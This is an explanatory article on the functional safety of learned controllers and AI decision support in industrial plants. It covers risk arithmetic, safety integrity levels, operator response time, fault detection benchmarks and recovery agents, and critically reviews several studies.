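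Engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate how often harm will occur. They estimate how often a dangerous event begins and multiply that by the chance that each layer fails. Suppose the tank overheats enough to need its trip once every ten years, and the trip fails on 0.5% of those occasions. The result is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 harmful events a year, or one in 2,000 years. A further layer that fails one time in ten would reduce this to one in 20,000 years.

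The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose one overheating event in fifty comes from something that also disables the trip, such as a power surge that damages both the heater control and the logic unit. About 2.5% of events then get past the trip instead of 0.5%, so harm becomes five times as frequent. A better logic unit would hardly help, because the shared cause now accounts for most of the risk.

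### Safety integrity levels and the demand rate

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries, sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how rarely they fail. The standards use one measure for functions that have to act at most once a year and another for those that act more often.

| Level | Share of demands on which the function fails (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent demands) |
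|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A trip that fails on 0.5% of demands falls within SIL 2. A trip might have this failure rate if it develops a hidden dangerous fault once in a hundred years and gets a full test every year. On average, such a fault lasts half a year before a test reveals it, so the trip is out of action 0.5% of the time.

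A learning controller can make the plant more dangerous without changing the safety system. Suppose the software finds that the tank produces more when it runs close to its limit, and the tank then needs the trip once a year instead of once in ten years. The trip still fails on 0.5% of demands, but the tank now has 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 harmful events a year, or one in 200 years. To get back to one in 2,000 years, the factory would need a trip that fails on only 0.05% of demands, which means a SIL 3 system. The cost of that system should be subtracted from the profit of running closer to the limit.

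Above one demand a year, simply multiplying the demand rate by the trip's probability of failure overstates the rate of harmful events. If the controller triggered the trip every month, the multiplication would give 12 × 0.005 = 0.06 harmful events a year. But the trip develops only 0.01 hidden faults a year, and each fault lets through one harmful event before somebody discovers it and repairs the trip. The true figure is therefore close to 0.01 a year, the rate at which the trip develops hidden faults. This is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which falls within SIL 1, one level lower than before for the same hardware because the controller triggers it more often.

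Plants can count demands on the safety system long before anyone gets hurt. If a new controller causes three safety trips on a tank in a year, when the old one caused one in a decade, the original safety calculation is no longer valid, even if the trip worked every time.

### Whether a learned component may carry a safety function

A trip at 95 °C only has to compare the temperature with a fixed limit, so there is no reason to learn it from data. Avoiding a learned model is harder for hazards that no simple rule can detect, such as a person stepping into the path of a machine, because a camera and a trained image model might be the only practical sensor.

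Mature safety standards give little help here. ISO/IEC report that these standards do not cover AI and that some expressly forbid it. The standards were developed to address random hardware failures, whose frequency engineers can estimate, and design mistakes, which recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers prevent design mistakes by writing a precise specification and checking the software against it. A learned model has no such specification, since its behaviour comes from data.

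ISO/IEC also object that more data can push a model towards common situations and away from the extreme but critical ones that a safety function exists to handle. They add that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. A learned trip would be hard to test as well. To show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.5% of demands, engineers would need about 600 successful trials in a row. If a real demand comes once in ten years, they would have to stage or simulate nearly all of those trials.

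The ISO/IEC document, TR 5469, is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. It classifies each use of AI by usage level and technology class, which Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) explain with a worked design in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. The six usage levels range from A1, where AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to D, where AI lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it. Engineers can develop and review class I technology fully with existing safety methods, class II only partly, and class III not at all.

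Flehmig and colleagues designed an AI system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen, which burns at concentrations from 4 to 75% in air. Leaked gas can build up in the enclosed space around the ship's tank. One model uses early sensor readings to estimate how fast the gas is escaping. A second forecasts how the cloud will spread and shows operators a map of the forecast with its uncertainty. Operators can then act before the concentration reaches the flammable limit. At that limit, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves regardless of what the AI predicts.

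The design belongs at level D because the shutdown works without the AI. Flehmig and colleagues add a guard that checks incoming data, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs, and a supervisor who can override the output. If any of these fails, the crew may take unnecessary action, but the shutdown still works. The remaining weakness is that the AI and the shutdown use the same sensor readings. A hydrogen sensor that wrongly reads zero could keep both from detecting hydrogen, so the plant needs enough sensors to tolerate the failure of one.

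The forecasts were off by about 0.018 on average, nearly twice the sensors' precision of 0.01. The data came from hydrogen releases in an open-ended test channel because Flehmig and colleagues knew of no publicly available data from a ship. The work is a good example of keeping AI advice separate from a safety function, but it doesn't yet show that crews would act on the forecasts in time.

By the same logic, most learning controllers belong outside the safety function, though not necessarily at level D. Level C covers AI that is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly. The tank's controller is at level C when it raises the demand on the trip tenfold, even if no wire or network connects the two.

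Standards bodies are turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps to design safety functions. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*). In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a draft and found no finished standard on the subject. A company that wants to put a learned model inside a safety function in December 2026 therefore has to justify it using a report without requirements and older standards written for other software.

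### The Triton attack

The failure figures for safety systems cover worn parts and design mistakes, but not deliberate attacks. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malicious software known as Triton. That August, some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down. Nobody was hurt. The security company FireEye, which described the attack in December 2017, thought the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage.

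The plant had separate safety controllers, as good practice requires, but the intruders could still reach them over a network. Separate hardware protects against a broken part, but stopping an intruder also requires separate access, including to the engineering computer that can change the trip logic. A physical key switch on the safety controllers could have blocked changes to their program, but it had been left in the position that allowed changes.

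An intruder who disables the tank's trip raises its chance of failure from 0.5% to 100%, and can then choose when the heater runs away. The trip failure and the heater runaway are no longer independent, so multiplying their probabilities no longer gives the chance of both happening. A learning controller doesn't need write access to the safety system, and such access would give an intruder another route to it. At most, the controller should be able to read whether the trip has acted.

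### How much time the operator has

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) point out in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* that an operator, unlike a trip, can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. (An IPL is an independent protection layer.) They are consultants who help plants set up human response IPLs, and they think many companies are too reluctant to rely on people. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies gave operator alarms no credit in their risk calculations, while others assumed that alarms cut risk by a factor of up to 100.

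Bridges and colleagues accept a one in ten chance of failure for an operator responding to an alarm, provided there is enough time. The allowed response time should be more than five minutes if the operator can handle the problem from the control room, and more than ten if someone has to go out into the plant. Ideally, this should be no more than half of the process safety time, so the process should allow at least ten or twenty minutes, respectively.

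The tank allows only three minutes when its heater is stuck at full power. Even if an alarm sounded the instant the heater stuck, the operator would have about 90 seconds under the half-time rule. The operator may well switch the heater off in time, but the factory can't count on it, so having an operator doesn't improve the estimate of one harmful event in 2,000 years.

A controller that runs closer to the limit also shortens this time. Starting from 88 °C, the same fault reaches the trip limit in about one minute and causes harm in less than two.

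Limits on the controller can restore time for the operator to respond if they still work during the fault. Suppose the hardware caps the heater at half power and an alarm sounds at 82 °C. The tank then takes another 12.5 minutes to reach 100 °C. Half of that is just over six minutes, which is enough for a response from the control room. The trip would act about eight minutes after the alarm, so the operator can respond first, with the trip as a backup. The drawbacks are a slower warm-up and an alarm only two degrees above the setpoint, which will sometimes sound unnecessarily.

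Even then, the one-in-ten figure doesn't apply automatically. Bridges and colleagues require a further calculation or data from the site if the operator has less than 15 minutes, has no explicit instructions, needs other people's help, or can't see whether the action worked. They also want every operator on every shift to train for the response, with regular drills to show that people complete it in time.

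Independence also matters for safeguards that rely on operators. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a risk review of storage spheres, where operators had to switch to another sphere before the first ran low. The review did not count the ordinary low-level alarm as a layer of protection, because the operators were already relying on that level reading when the mistake happened. It did count an alarm from the safety system's own level transmitters as a possible layer, which left operators more than an hour to switch.

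HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the UK safety regulator, treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses as one function. If a plant relies on that function to cut the risk of a major accident by more than a factor of ten, the function has to meet IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems. An operator is therefore not a cheap replacement for a SIL 2 trip.

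### Alarm load

Drills probably underestimate response times, because the alarm is usually the only problem in a drill. Process Improvement Institute (2011) observes that operators are almost always busy with other tasks when a real alarm sounds, and that nobody can predict the state of the rest of the process at that moment.

One fault often sets off many alarms. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Control engineers call it an alarm flood when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Even accurate alarms can be useless in a flood, because nobody has time to find the one that matters.

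Learned software could help by grouping alarms that share a cause, but CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract operators, add to their mental load and can lead to further mistakes. CISA's example requirements for a maintenance system include that erroneous alarms be rare and come with enough context for operators to act on them. An alarm that reads "heater power is 25% higher than usual for 80 °C" gives the operator something to check, while "anomaly score 0.93" lacks that context.

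### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation* in 1983, four decades before learned controllers reached chemical plants. She argued that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, and then leave operators the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which are usually the hardest and rarest.

Operators are also left with the job of monitoring the system. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. A good controller makes this worse because it gives the operator less to see.

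An online learner can also delay the discovery of a fault. If the tank's heater slowly weakens, the learner raises the power to compensate, and the screen shows a steady 80 °C until the heater has lost 70% of its strength. The temperature then begins to fall, and the operator takes over a tank with no spare heating capacity. A display of heater power next to the temperature would have shown the trend months earlier.

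Manual skill fades when people don't use it, yet an operator who has to take over from automation needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the most spending on operator training. CISA warns that when factories use AI, staff may likewise lose the ability to run equipment by hand, and may miss safety information that the AI has missed. It recommends that staff learn to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses.

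Neither source measures how quickly the skill disappears in a chemical plant, but operators can lose much of their practice. At Yokkaichi, operators used to make adjustments every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 rounds a year. An operator hired since the learned controller took over may never have run the tower by hand for a full shift.

Keeping operators practised in manual control needn't cost much. If each of four crews at Yokkaichi ran the tower manually for one eight-hour shift a month, the steam used to hold the liquid level would rise by about 3% overall, because manual control uses about two thirds more than the learned controller does. The plant would also risk making some off-specification product. Practising on a simulator avoids both the extra steam use and the product risk, but it can't prepare operators for faults that the simulator's programmers never thought of.

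### Experiments with AI advice

AI can tell the operator what to do when something goes wrong, instead of taking over the process. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested this with 47 chemical engineering graduate students, who ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. All had an alarm list and on-screen procedures. About half also had software that showed the likely cause of a problem, sometimes before the alarm sounded, and recommended a response.

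The recommendations came from two models. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge identified the fault and gave a safe range for the correction. A reinforcement learning model then proposed an exact value, such as how far to open a valve. If the value fell outside the range, the student saw only the range.

Each student worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic control of a tank's pressure failed. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and its backup started slowly. In the third, the cooling controls failed and alarms piled up. The obvious fix didn't work, so the student had to call for a field operator and keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

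| Measure | Students with AI advice, compared with those without |
|---|---|
| Time to react and to recover | Shorter |
| Match with the expert response | Closer |
| Alarms set off | Fewer |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Final outcome for the plant | Nearly the same |
| Situational awareness | Lower |

Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The paper's abstract says it increased, but the comparison between the groups shows it fell, and the discussion warns of over-reliance. Eye-tracking recordings are consistent with a fall, since students with AI advice looked mainly at the suggestions and less at the procedures.

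Within the AI group, students who understood the system better were more aware of the situation, those who followed its suggestions more closely recovered faster, and those who trusted it more reacted sooner. But the experiment treated the suggestions as the ideal response and never tested what happens when the AI is wrong. It therefore can't show whether the advantage of reacting sooner when the advice is good outweighs the danger when it is bad.

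Another reason for caution is that the participants were students who rated their familiarity with control rooms at only 2 out of 5. Experienced operators might gain less from the advice or question it more. The paper also gives group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48 instead of 47. The discrepancy is too small to overturn the findings, but the outcomes were so close that the experiment supports claims about speed and workload better than claims about safety.

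An earlier experiment found a clearer benefit. Abbas and colleagues report that Hsieh and colleagues (2012) gave 32 graduate students software that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. The software cut both errors and decision time by 25%. Choosing a procedure from a long list is a narrower task than stabilising a plant, and a computer is well suited to it.

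Abbas and colleagues also trained a model on alarms, process readings and screen use to predict whether a student was about to fail. Its predictions were right 95.8% of the time. They suggest that such software could offer to take over when an operator is overloaded. This would reverse the usual arrangement, in which the person is the backup, and give the AI control when the operator is least able to check it.

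### When human approval protects

Approval is a real safeguard if the operator has the time, information and freedom to say no. During the six-month advisory phase at Yokkaichi, operators judged suggested settings for valves they had been adjusting themselves for years. They knew what a sensible setting looked like, and if they rejected a suggestion, they just carried on with their normal job.

If every change by the tank's controller needed approval, the operator would receive 480 requests in an eight-hour shift, or one a minute. No operator could examine that many and do anything else, but an operator could carefully examine one new setpoint for each batch.

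More time doesn't help if the operator has only the same readings as the software. Suppose the tank is at 84 °C, but its probe reads 8 degrees low and shows 76 °C. The software proposes a power of 0.68 to bring the tank back to 80 °C. An operator who checks the arithmetic will find it correct and approve the proposal. The tank will then heat to 87.6 °C. The approval screen should also show the reading from the safety system's separate probe, which would have exposed the error.

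Bridges and colleagues hold that an operator whose mistake starts an event can't also count as protection against it, because whatever caused the mistake, such as tiredness or a wrong belief about the process, is probably still there. This applies to an operator who approves a bad setting and then has to respond when the alarm sounds ten minutes later.

Approval records give a first hint of whether operator approval works as a safeguard. If operators have accepted all 5,000 suggestions, either the software is excellent or nobody is checking, and the plant can't tell which from the records alone. It can find out by mixing wrong suggestions into simulator drills. Operators would have to reject 29 wrong suggestions in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. Without such evidence, the plant's risk calculation should assume that operators catch no wrong suggestions.

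## Self-diagnosis and automatic recovery

One bad temperature probe can mislead the operator, the safety filter and the learning controller at the same time. Self-diagnosis software tries to detect such faults from the plant's data. It predicts what a sensor should read, compares the prediction with the actual reading, accumulates evidence of a fault, isolates the cause and responds. An error in an early step carries through to the response, and even a well-executed repair does harm if it is made to the wrong part.

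### Residuals and the cumulative-sum test

The comparison step produces a residual, the difference between what a sensor reports and what a model of the plant predicts. For the tank, the software takes the last reading y and the heater power u, and calculates

residual r = next reading − [y + 10u − 0.05(y − 20)]

If the tank and probe are healthy and there is no noise, r is zero. Real readings jitter, so an alarm on every small residual would never stop. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) ignores small residuals and adds up the rest. It keeps a running total S and updates it every minute:

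S_new = max(0, S + |r| − 0.5)

The 0.5 °C is the allowance, and the alarm sounds when S passes a threshold of 2 °C. S can't fall below zero, so a quiet week doesn't leave a negative total that would hide a later fault. The examples below ignore noise.

Suppose the probe suddenly starts to read 8 °C too low. The residual is 8 °C, S jumps to 7.5, and the alarm sounds at once. A minute later, the software bases its prediction on a reading that is already 8 °C too low, so the residual shrinks to 8 − 0.95 × 8 = 0.4 °C, which is below the allowance. If an operator resets the alarm without replacing the probe, the test will not detect the fault again.

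A slowly growing error is harder to detect. If the probe's error grows by 0.1 °C a minute, the residual after t minutes is 0.1(t + 1) − 0.95 × 0.1t = 0.1 + 0.005t. The residual exceeds the allowance only after minute 80, and S reaches the threshold near minute 108, when the probe reads almost 11 °C too low. Suppose a learner requests full heat throughout, keeping the displayed temperature as close to the 90 °C limit as the barrier filter allows. The filter limits only the displayed temperature, so the true temperature climbs by about 0.075 °C a minute and reaches the trip limit of 95 °C at about minute 72. The independent safety system would then shut the tank down more than half an hour before the diagnosis software raised an alarm.

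The software could find this fault much sooner by predicting the temperature from the heater power alone, without correcting the prediction with new readings. The residual would then equal the probe's whole error, and the alarm would sound at minute 11. But errors in the model would also build up. If the room warmed from 20 to 23 °C, this version would raise a false alarm after nine minutes, while the residual in the original test would be only 0.15 °C, too small to trigger an alarm.

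A detector that keeps relearning what is normal may never raise the alarm. Suppose the software subtracts the average residual of the past hour to adapt to seasons and new products. With the slow probe error, each new residual is only about 0.15 °C above that average, which is below the allowance, however wrong the probe becomes. Engineers can guard against this by running a second detector with a fixed baseline and changing that baseline only after someone has checked the probe.

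### Isolating the cause

An alarm shows that the measured tank temperature differs from the model's prediction, but several faults can cause the same difference. Software can tell some of them apart by running a small experiment, such as doubling the heater power for one minute, or by reading a second probe. Each fault in the table starts with a residual of −0.6 °C.

| Fault | Residual at power 0.3 | Residual at power 0.6 | Second probe |
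|---|---|---|---|
| The heater has lost a fifth of its strength | −0.6 °C | −1.2 °C | Agrees with the first |
| The first probe's reading falls by 0.6 °C a minute | About −0.6 °C | About −0.6 °C | Reads higher, by a growing amount |
| The room has cooled from 20 to 8 °C | −0.6 °C | −0.6 °C | Agrees with the first |

The experiment identifies a heater fault but can't tell whether the first probe or the room is the cause of a problem. The second probe identifies a fault in the first but can't tell whether the heater or the room is the cause, so both checks are needed to distinguish all three. An unlisted fault, such as cold liquid leaking into the tank, would probably be labeled as the listed fault it most resembles.

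### False alarms when faults are rare

A fault-detection test that checks a tank once a minute runs 525,600 times a year. If 0.1% of those checks produce false alarms, the operator gets about 526 false alarms a year, or ten a week. Suppose the tank has two real faults a year and the test detects both. Only two of the 528 alarms are then real, and an operator who ignores every alarm will be right 99.6% of the time. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about four in a million checks.

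Requiring two alarms in consecutive minutes would reduce false alarms to about one every two years if they were independent. They often aren't, because a warm afternoon that triggers one false alarm can trigger another a minute later.

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) does the same conversion for detectors that decide every 30 seconds. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. Those figures would help a plant manager choose a detector, but researchers more often report an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged records that are truly abnormal, with recall, the share of abnormal records that the detector flags.

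### What the benchmarks measure

Much of the published evidence comes from two datasets. One is from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. The version in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) has 20 kinds of fault and is sampled every three minutes. Most advanced detectors learn to reconstruct fault-free data and raise an alarm when the reconstruction error, a kind of residual, gets too large.

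The Secure Water Treatment dataset (SWaT) comes from a small working treatment plant in Singapore. According to *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019), it records 51 sensor and actuator signals over seven normal days and four days with 36 attacks. F1 scores on SWaT range from 0.35 to 0.93 across the twelve methods listed in *Two-phase Dual COPOD Method for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control System* (2023), whose own method scores highest. Newer methods don't always score higher than older ones. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) reports 0.879 for principal component analysis, a much older statistical technique, and attributes this to the many linear relations between the plant's signals.

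Precision measured record by record can understate how often an anomaly detector raises false alarms. The neural network in *Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (2018) had a precision of 97.6% by record. When results were counted by event, it found 25 of 34 anomalies and raised seven false alarms, so about one alarm in five was false. The paper also warns that F1 overweights long anomalies and underweights short ones, which can be just as dangerous.

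A scoring practice called point adjustment inflates results much further by counting a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. *Position* (2024), a critique of research on anomaly detection, included random guesses among its test methods to expose the problem. A detector that flags one second in a hundred at random will almost certainly flag at least one second of a ten-minute attack, and point adjustment then counts all 600 seconds as detected. If attacks fill a tenth of the record, this detector gets an F1 score of about 0.96, compared with 0.02 without the adjustment. Some newer work, such as *PhaseNet++* (2026), omits the adjustment.

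Under the SWaT labels, a detector can also lose points for false alarms when it correctly flags the recovery period after an attack as abnormal. The plant can take a long time to return to normal, and the 2019 paper on lightweight networks shows this slow recovery for a water-level sensor. The 2021 survey adds that almost none of the papers state which version of the dataset they used, so even honestly reported scores may not be comparable.

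The objection to Tennessee Eastman is more basic, since its data come from a simulator rather than a real plant. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes it as the only larger dataset previously available for chemical processes. Real data are now appearing. *NoBOOM* includes labelled records from a running process at the chemical company BASF. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 detectors on data from continuously operated pilot plants. Average scores were far below those usually reported for the simulator, and no method was best throughout.

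Those tests used ordinary process faults. Blakely compared 11 detectors on Tennessee Eastman data and on records from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, adding the same disturbances to both to imitate attacks. The table gives the share of disturbed samples that the best detector of each type flagged, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Disturbance | Simulator, classical statistics | Simulator, neural network | Real plant, classical statistics | Real plant, neural network |
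|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Growing sensor noise | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Old readings replayed as live ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural networks lost nearly all their performance on the real plant, while the classical methods kept most of theirs. A score of 0.10 is not as bad as it looks, because flagging one sample in ten during a long drift would still alert an operator. The plant also ran almost entirely at steady state, which favours simple statistics. Blakely expects learned models to do better during start-ups and product changes, but the record contained no start-ups and very few transitions of any kind. The study compared only one simulator with one plant of a different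 type, so it can't show how much of the drop came from simulation.

One classical detector had the same weakness as the tank's cumulative-sum test. It looked for changes between consecutive readings, and on the real plant it did no better than chance at detecting a constant offset, while at least one other classical detector flagged nearly every sample of the same disturbance. The change-based detector also missed sensors frozen far from their normal value, which detectors that compare levels caught easily. A plant is therefore safer with a few detectors that measure different things than with several similar ones.

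### Fault or attack

If a tank's temperature reading suddenly drops by 8 °C, the cause could be a worn probe or an intruder who alters the reading on its way to the controller. The residual, which is the difference between the measured and expected temperature, is the same in both cases. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) points out that an attacker can also imitate a fault deliberately, and that misclassifying the anomaly can lead to a harmful remedy.

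A worn probe and an intruder call for nearly opposite responses. If the probe is worn, the software should switch to a spare and keep the network open so that a specialist can examine the tank remotely. If there is an intruder, the spare's reading may pass through the same compromised connection, so staff should cut the connection. They should also copy the controller's memory before anyone restarts it, because a restart could erase the evidence.

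*Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) draws on interviews with 19 people, including researchers, security experts and engineers at steel and water plants. They said that a fault reported as an attack causes panic and may shut down whole units at great cost. They added that staff who treat an attack as a fault may skip the forensic work and leave the attacker's entry point open.

Process data alone often isn't enough to identify the cause, so the plant needs other evidence. A technician can hold a separate thermometer against the tank, compare the controller's program with a stored copy, and check who has logged in. Someone can turn the heater off at a local switch while these checks are under way. This may ruin a batch, but it is safe whatever the cause.

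### Carrying on after a fault

Fault-tolerant control keeps a plant running acceptably after part of it fails. One method replaces a failed sensor's reading with an estimate. If the tank's probe fails, the software can start from the last good reading and calculate the temperature from the heater power. If the room then warms from 20 to 30 °C, the software keeps its estimate at 80 °C while the true temperature rises towards 90 °C. The estimate is wrong by 2 degrees within five minutes and by 5 degrees within fourteen.

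An estimate that replaces a lost sensor reading needs a time limit, after which the plant shuts down or a person takes over. Without a reading to compare with its prediction, the software can't calculate a residual, so it can't detect a second fault.

Reconfigured control changes the control rule to suit the equipment that still works. If the tank has two heaters at a power of 0.15 each and one fails, the other can go to 0.3. This is safe only if the diagnosis is right. The weak-heater repair described at the start raised the power to 0.375, which would heat the tank to the trip limit if the heater were healthy and the probe were bad. Limiting the steady power that automatic repairs can set to 0.35 would prevent the same mistake from heating the tank past 90 °C.

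A restart often clears a frozen program, but the physical process continues while the controller restarts. Suppose the tank's PLC takes two minutes to restart. If its output stays at full power, the tank heats from 80 to 93.7 °C, and if the output drops to zero, the tank cools to about 74 °C. Engineers have to choose between these behaviours in the hardware, because the software isn't running during the restart.

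Restarting an assembly machine is harder because it may stop with half-finished workpieces in its grippers. *Fault-Tolerant control of programmable logic controller-based production systems with deep reinforcement learning* presents a proof of concept in which learned policies restart such machines automatically. It focuses on assembly and logistics equipment with many simple moving tools and limited means of tracking workpieces.

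### The beverage study

*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control* (González-Potes, Felix-Cuadras et al., 2025) describes a learned controller used in daily production at VivaWild Beverages, a juice maker in Colima, Mexico. It runs the plant's cleaning system, which pumps acid, caustic, sanitiser and water through the production equipment. The volume in the circuit must stay between 100 and 200 litres, and the flow must stay at or above 1.5 litres a second because a slower flow can leave contamination behind.

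Two learned policies control the inlet and outlet pumps. Each receives only the present volume and the last command to each pump. They trained on 70,000 simulated runs in four stages of increasing difficulty, and in the last stage the equipment's properties varied by up to 50%. They advanced only after 500 simulated runs without breaking a limit. In the plant, a filter also corrects any command that would break a limit.

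González-Potes and colleagues give detailed results for three tests on different cleaning circuits, which lasted 30 minutes in total and were chosen as typical of more than 37 runs. The volume's standard deviation was 2.9 to 5.3% of its mean, against an industry standard of 10%, and neither limit was broken. The system has run since July 2025, and the team reports no violations in six months of production.

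These results provide little evidence about fault tolerance. The only disturbances in the tests were normal events in a cleaning system, such as valves switching and pumps starting or stopping. None of the three tests disabled a sensor or used a worn pump, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has rigorously evaluated wear over months or years. Ordinary rules handle the real failures by discarding implausible readings, triggering an emergency stop after three consecutive communication failures, and shutting the system down if the control program hangs. A separate hardware circuit can also stop the pumps. The study does not compare the system with a conventional controller. According to the paper, that comparison would have needed extra sensors and put production at risk.

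The claim that production never broke the flow limit has a further weakness, because it depends on calculated flow values. Engineers removed the flow meters after the tests, and software now reconstructs the flow afterwards from other data. In the tests, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.96 with temporary meters. Correlation measures whether two signals rise and fall together, so an estimate that was always 0.6 litres a second too high would still have a perfect correlation. It would show a healthy 2.0 litres a second when the true flow was 1.4.

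The paper also gives 1,769 both as the number of samples in the three tests and as the number of cleaning cycles in six months. At the stated four to six cycles a day, there would be roughly 700 to 1,100 cycles in six months, so the second figure is probably a mistake. The study is decent evidence that a learned controller can run a cleaning system for months, but its evidence on recovery from broken equipment is much weaker.

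### An agent that decides when to reboot

Some recovery software responds to intruders. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent to decide when to reset parts of a small industrial network. The network has two operator screens, an engineering workstation, two PLCs and two water tanks, all implemented in software. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to reach the PLCs and tamper with the tanks.

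Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of network packets. It can reset one of the three supervisory computers, one of the two tank processes, or everything, or it can do nothing. A reset reboots the target and changes its password and network address, which locks the attacker out but may interrupt production.

The agent learns to minimise a total penalty. A tampered tank adds 10 points per period, and a computer under the attacker's control adds 1.5, or 3.5 once the attacker has learned from it how to control the tanks. Resetting a computer adds 2 points, a tank process 3, and the whole system 12. If the agent looked only one period ahead, resetting a tank process would be worthwhile once the chance of tampering passed 30%. A tampered tank stays that way until a reset, so looking further ahead can justify resetting on much weaker evidence.

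The agent can't see the attacker, so the best version keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them with each set of packet counts. Le and Stadler first ran the replica network for 40,000 periods, about 14 days, to measure how each attacker action changes the traffic. They then spent about an hour training the agent in a faster simulation, and tested it on the replica against three kinds of attacker, with 20 runs of 100 periods for each. It performed nearly as well as an agent that could see everything, and better than two versions that worked directly from recent packet counts.

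Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent updates its guesses with a model that includes the attacker's behaviour, which a factory would not have for an unfamiliar intruder. Le and Stadler did not test the agent on other networks or against other types of attack.

A bigger obstacle for factories is that the agent doesn't account for operational safety, which Le and Stadler leave for future work. Resetting a process carries a 3-point penalty whether its tank is idle or close to a dangerous temperature. The agent's model also has no category for ordinary faults, so it might mistake unusual traffic from a failing PLC for an intrusion. False alarms matter more here because the agent acts on them. If it needlessly reset a process in 0.1% of its 2,880 daily decisions, it would interrupt production about three times a day. A factory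 could let such an agent reset an operator's screen automatically, but let it reboot a PLC only when the process is in a safe state and a person approves.

### How self-repair can hide wear

Successful repairs remove the symptoms that would have prompted someone to inspect the equipment. An online learner that compensates for a weakening heater hides the wear from an operator who watches only the temperature. If it also corrects the model that predicts the temperature, the residual stays near zero and the cumulative-sum test does not detect the wear either. The table shows a heater that loses 1% of its original strength every week.

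| Week | Heater strength left | Power needed to hold 80 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 20 | 80% | 0.375 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70 | 30% | 1.00 |

The size of the corrections shows the wear. Software could order an inspection when the power needed at 80 °C passes 0.375, which would leave about 50 weeks to replace the heater. The software would have to compare that power with the value from when the heater was new, because the change since last week would again look normal.

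González-Potes and colleagues suggest that their controller's consistency makes worn equipment easier to notice, since any change in performance must come from the equipment. That is plausible for wear the controller can't correct. But if the controller compensates for a weak pump by running it faster, the volume will stay steady and the wear will show up only in the pump commands.

Restarts and spare parts hide problems in a similar way. A PLC that freezes once a week and restarts in two minutes is available 99.98% of the time, which looks excellent in a monthly report even if the freezes come from a failing power supply. A tank that has switched to its spare probe appears to work normally, although it no longer has a backup. Maintenance staff therefore need a record of every automatic repair and a limit on how many the system may make before someone inspects the equipment.

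## Protecting the data and the learned model

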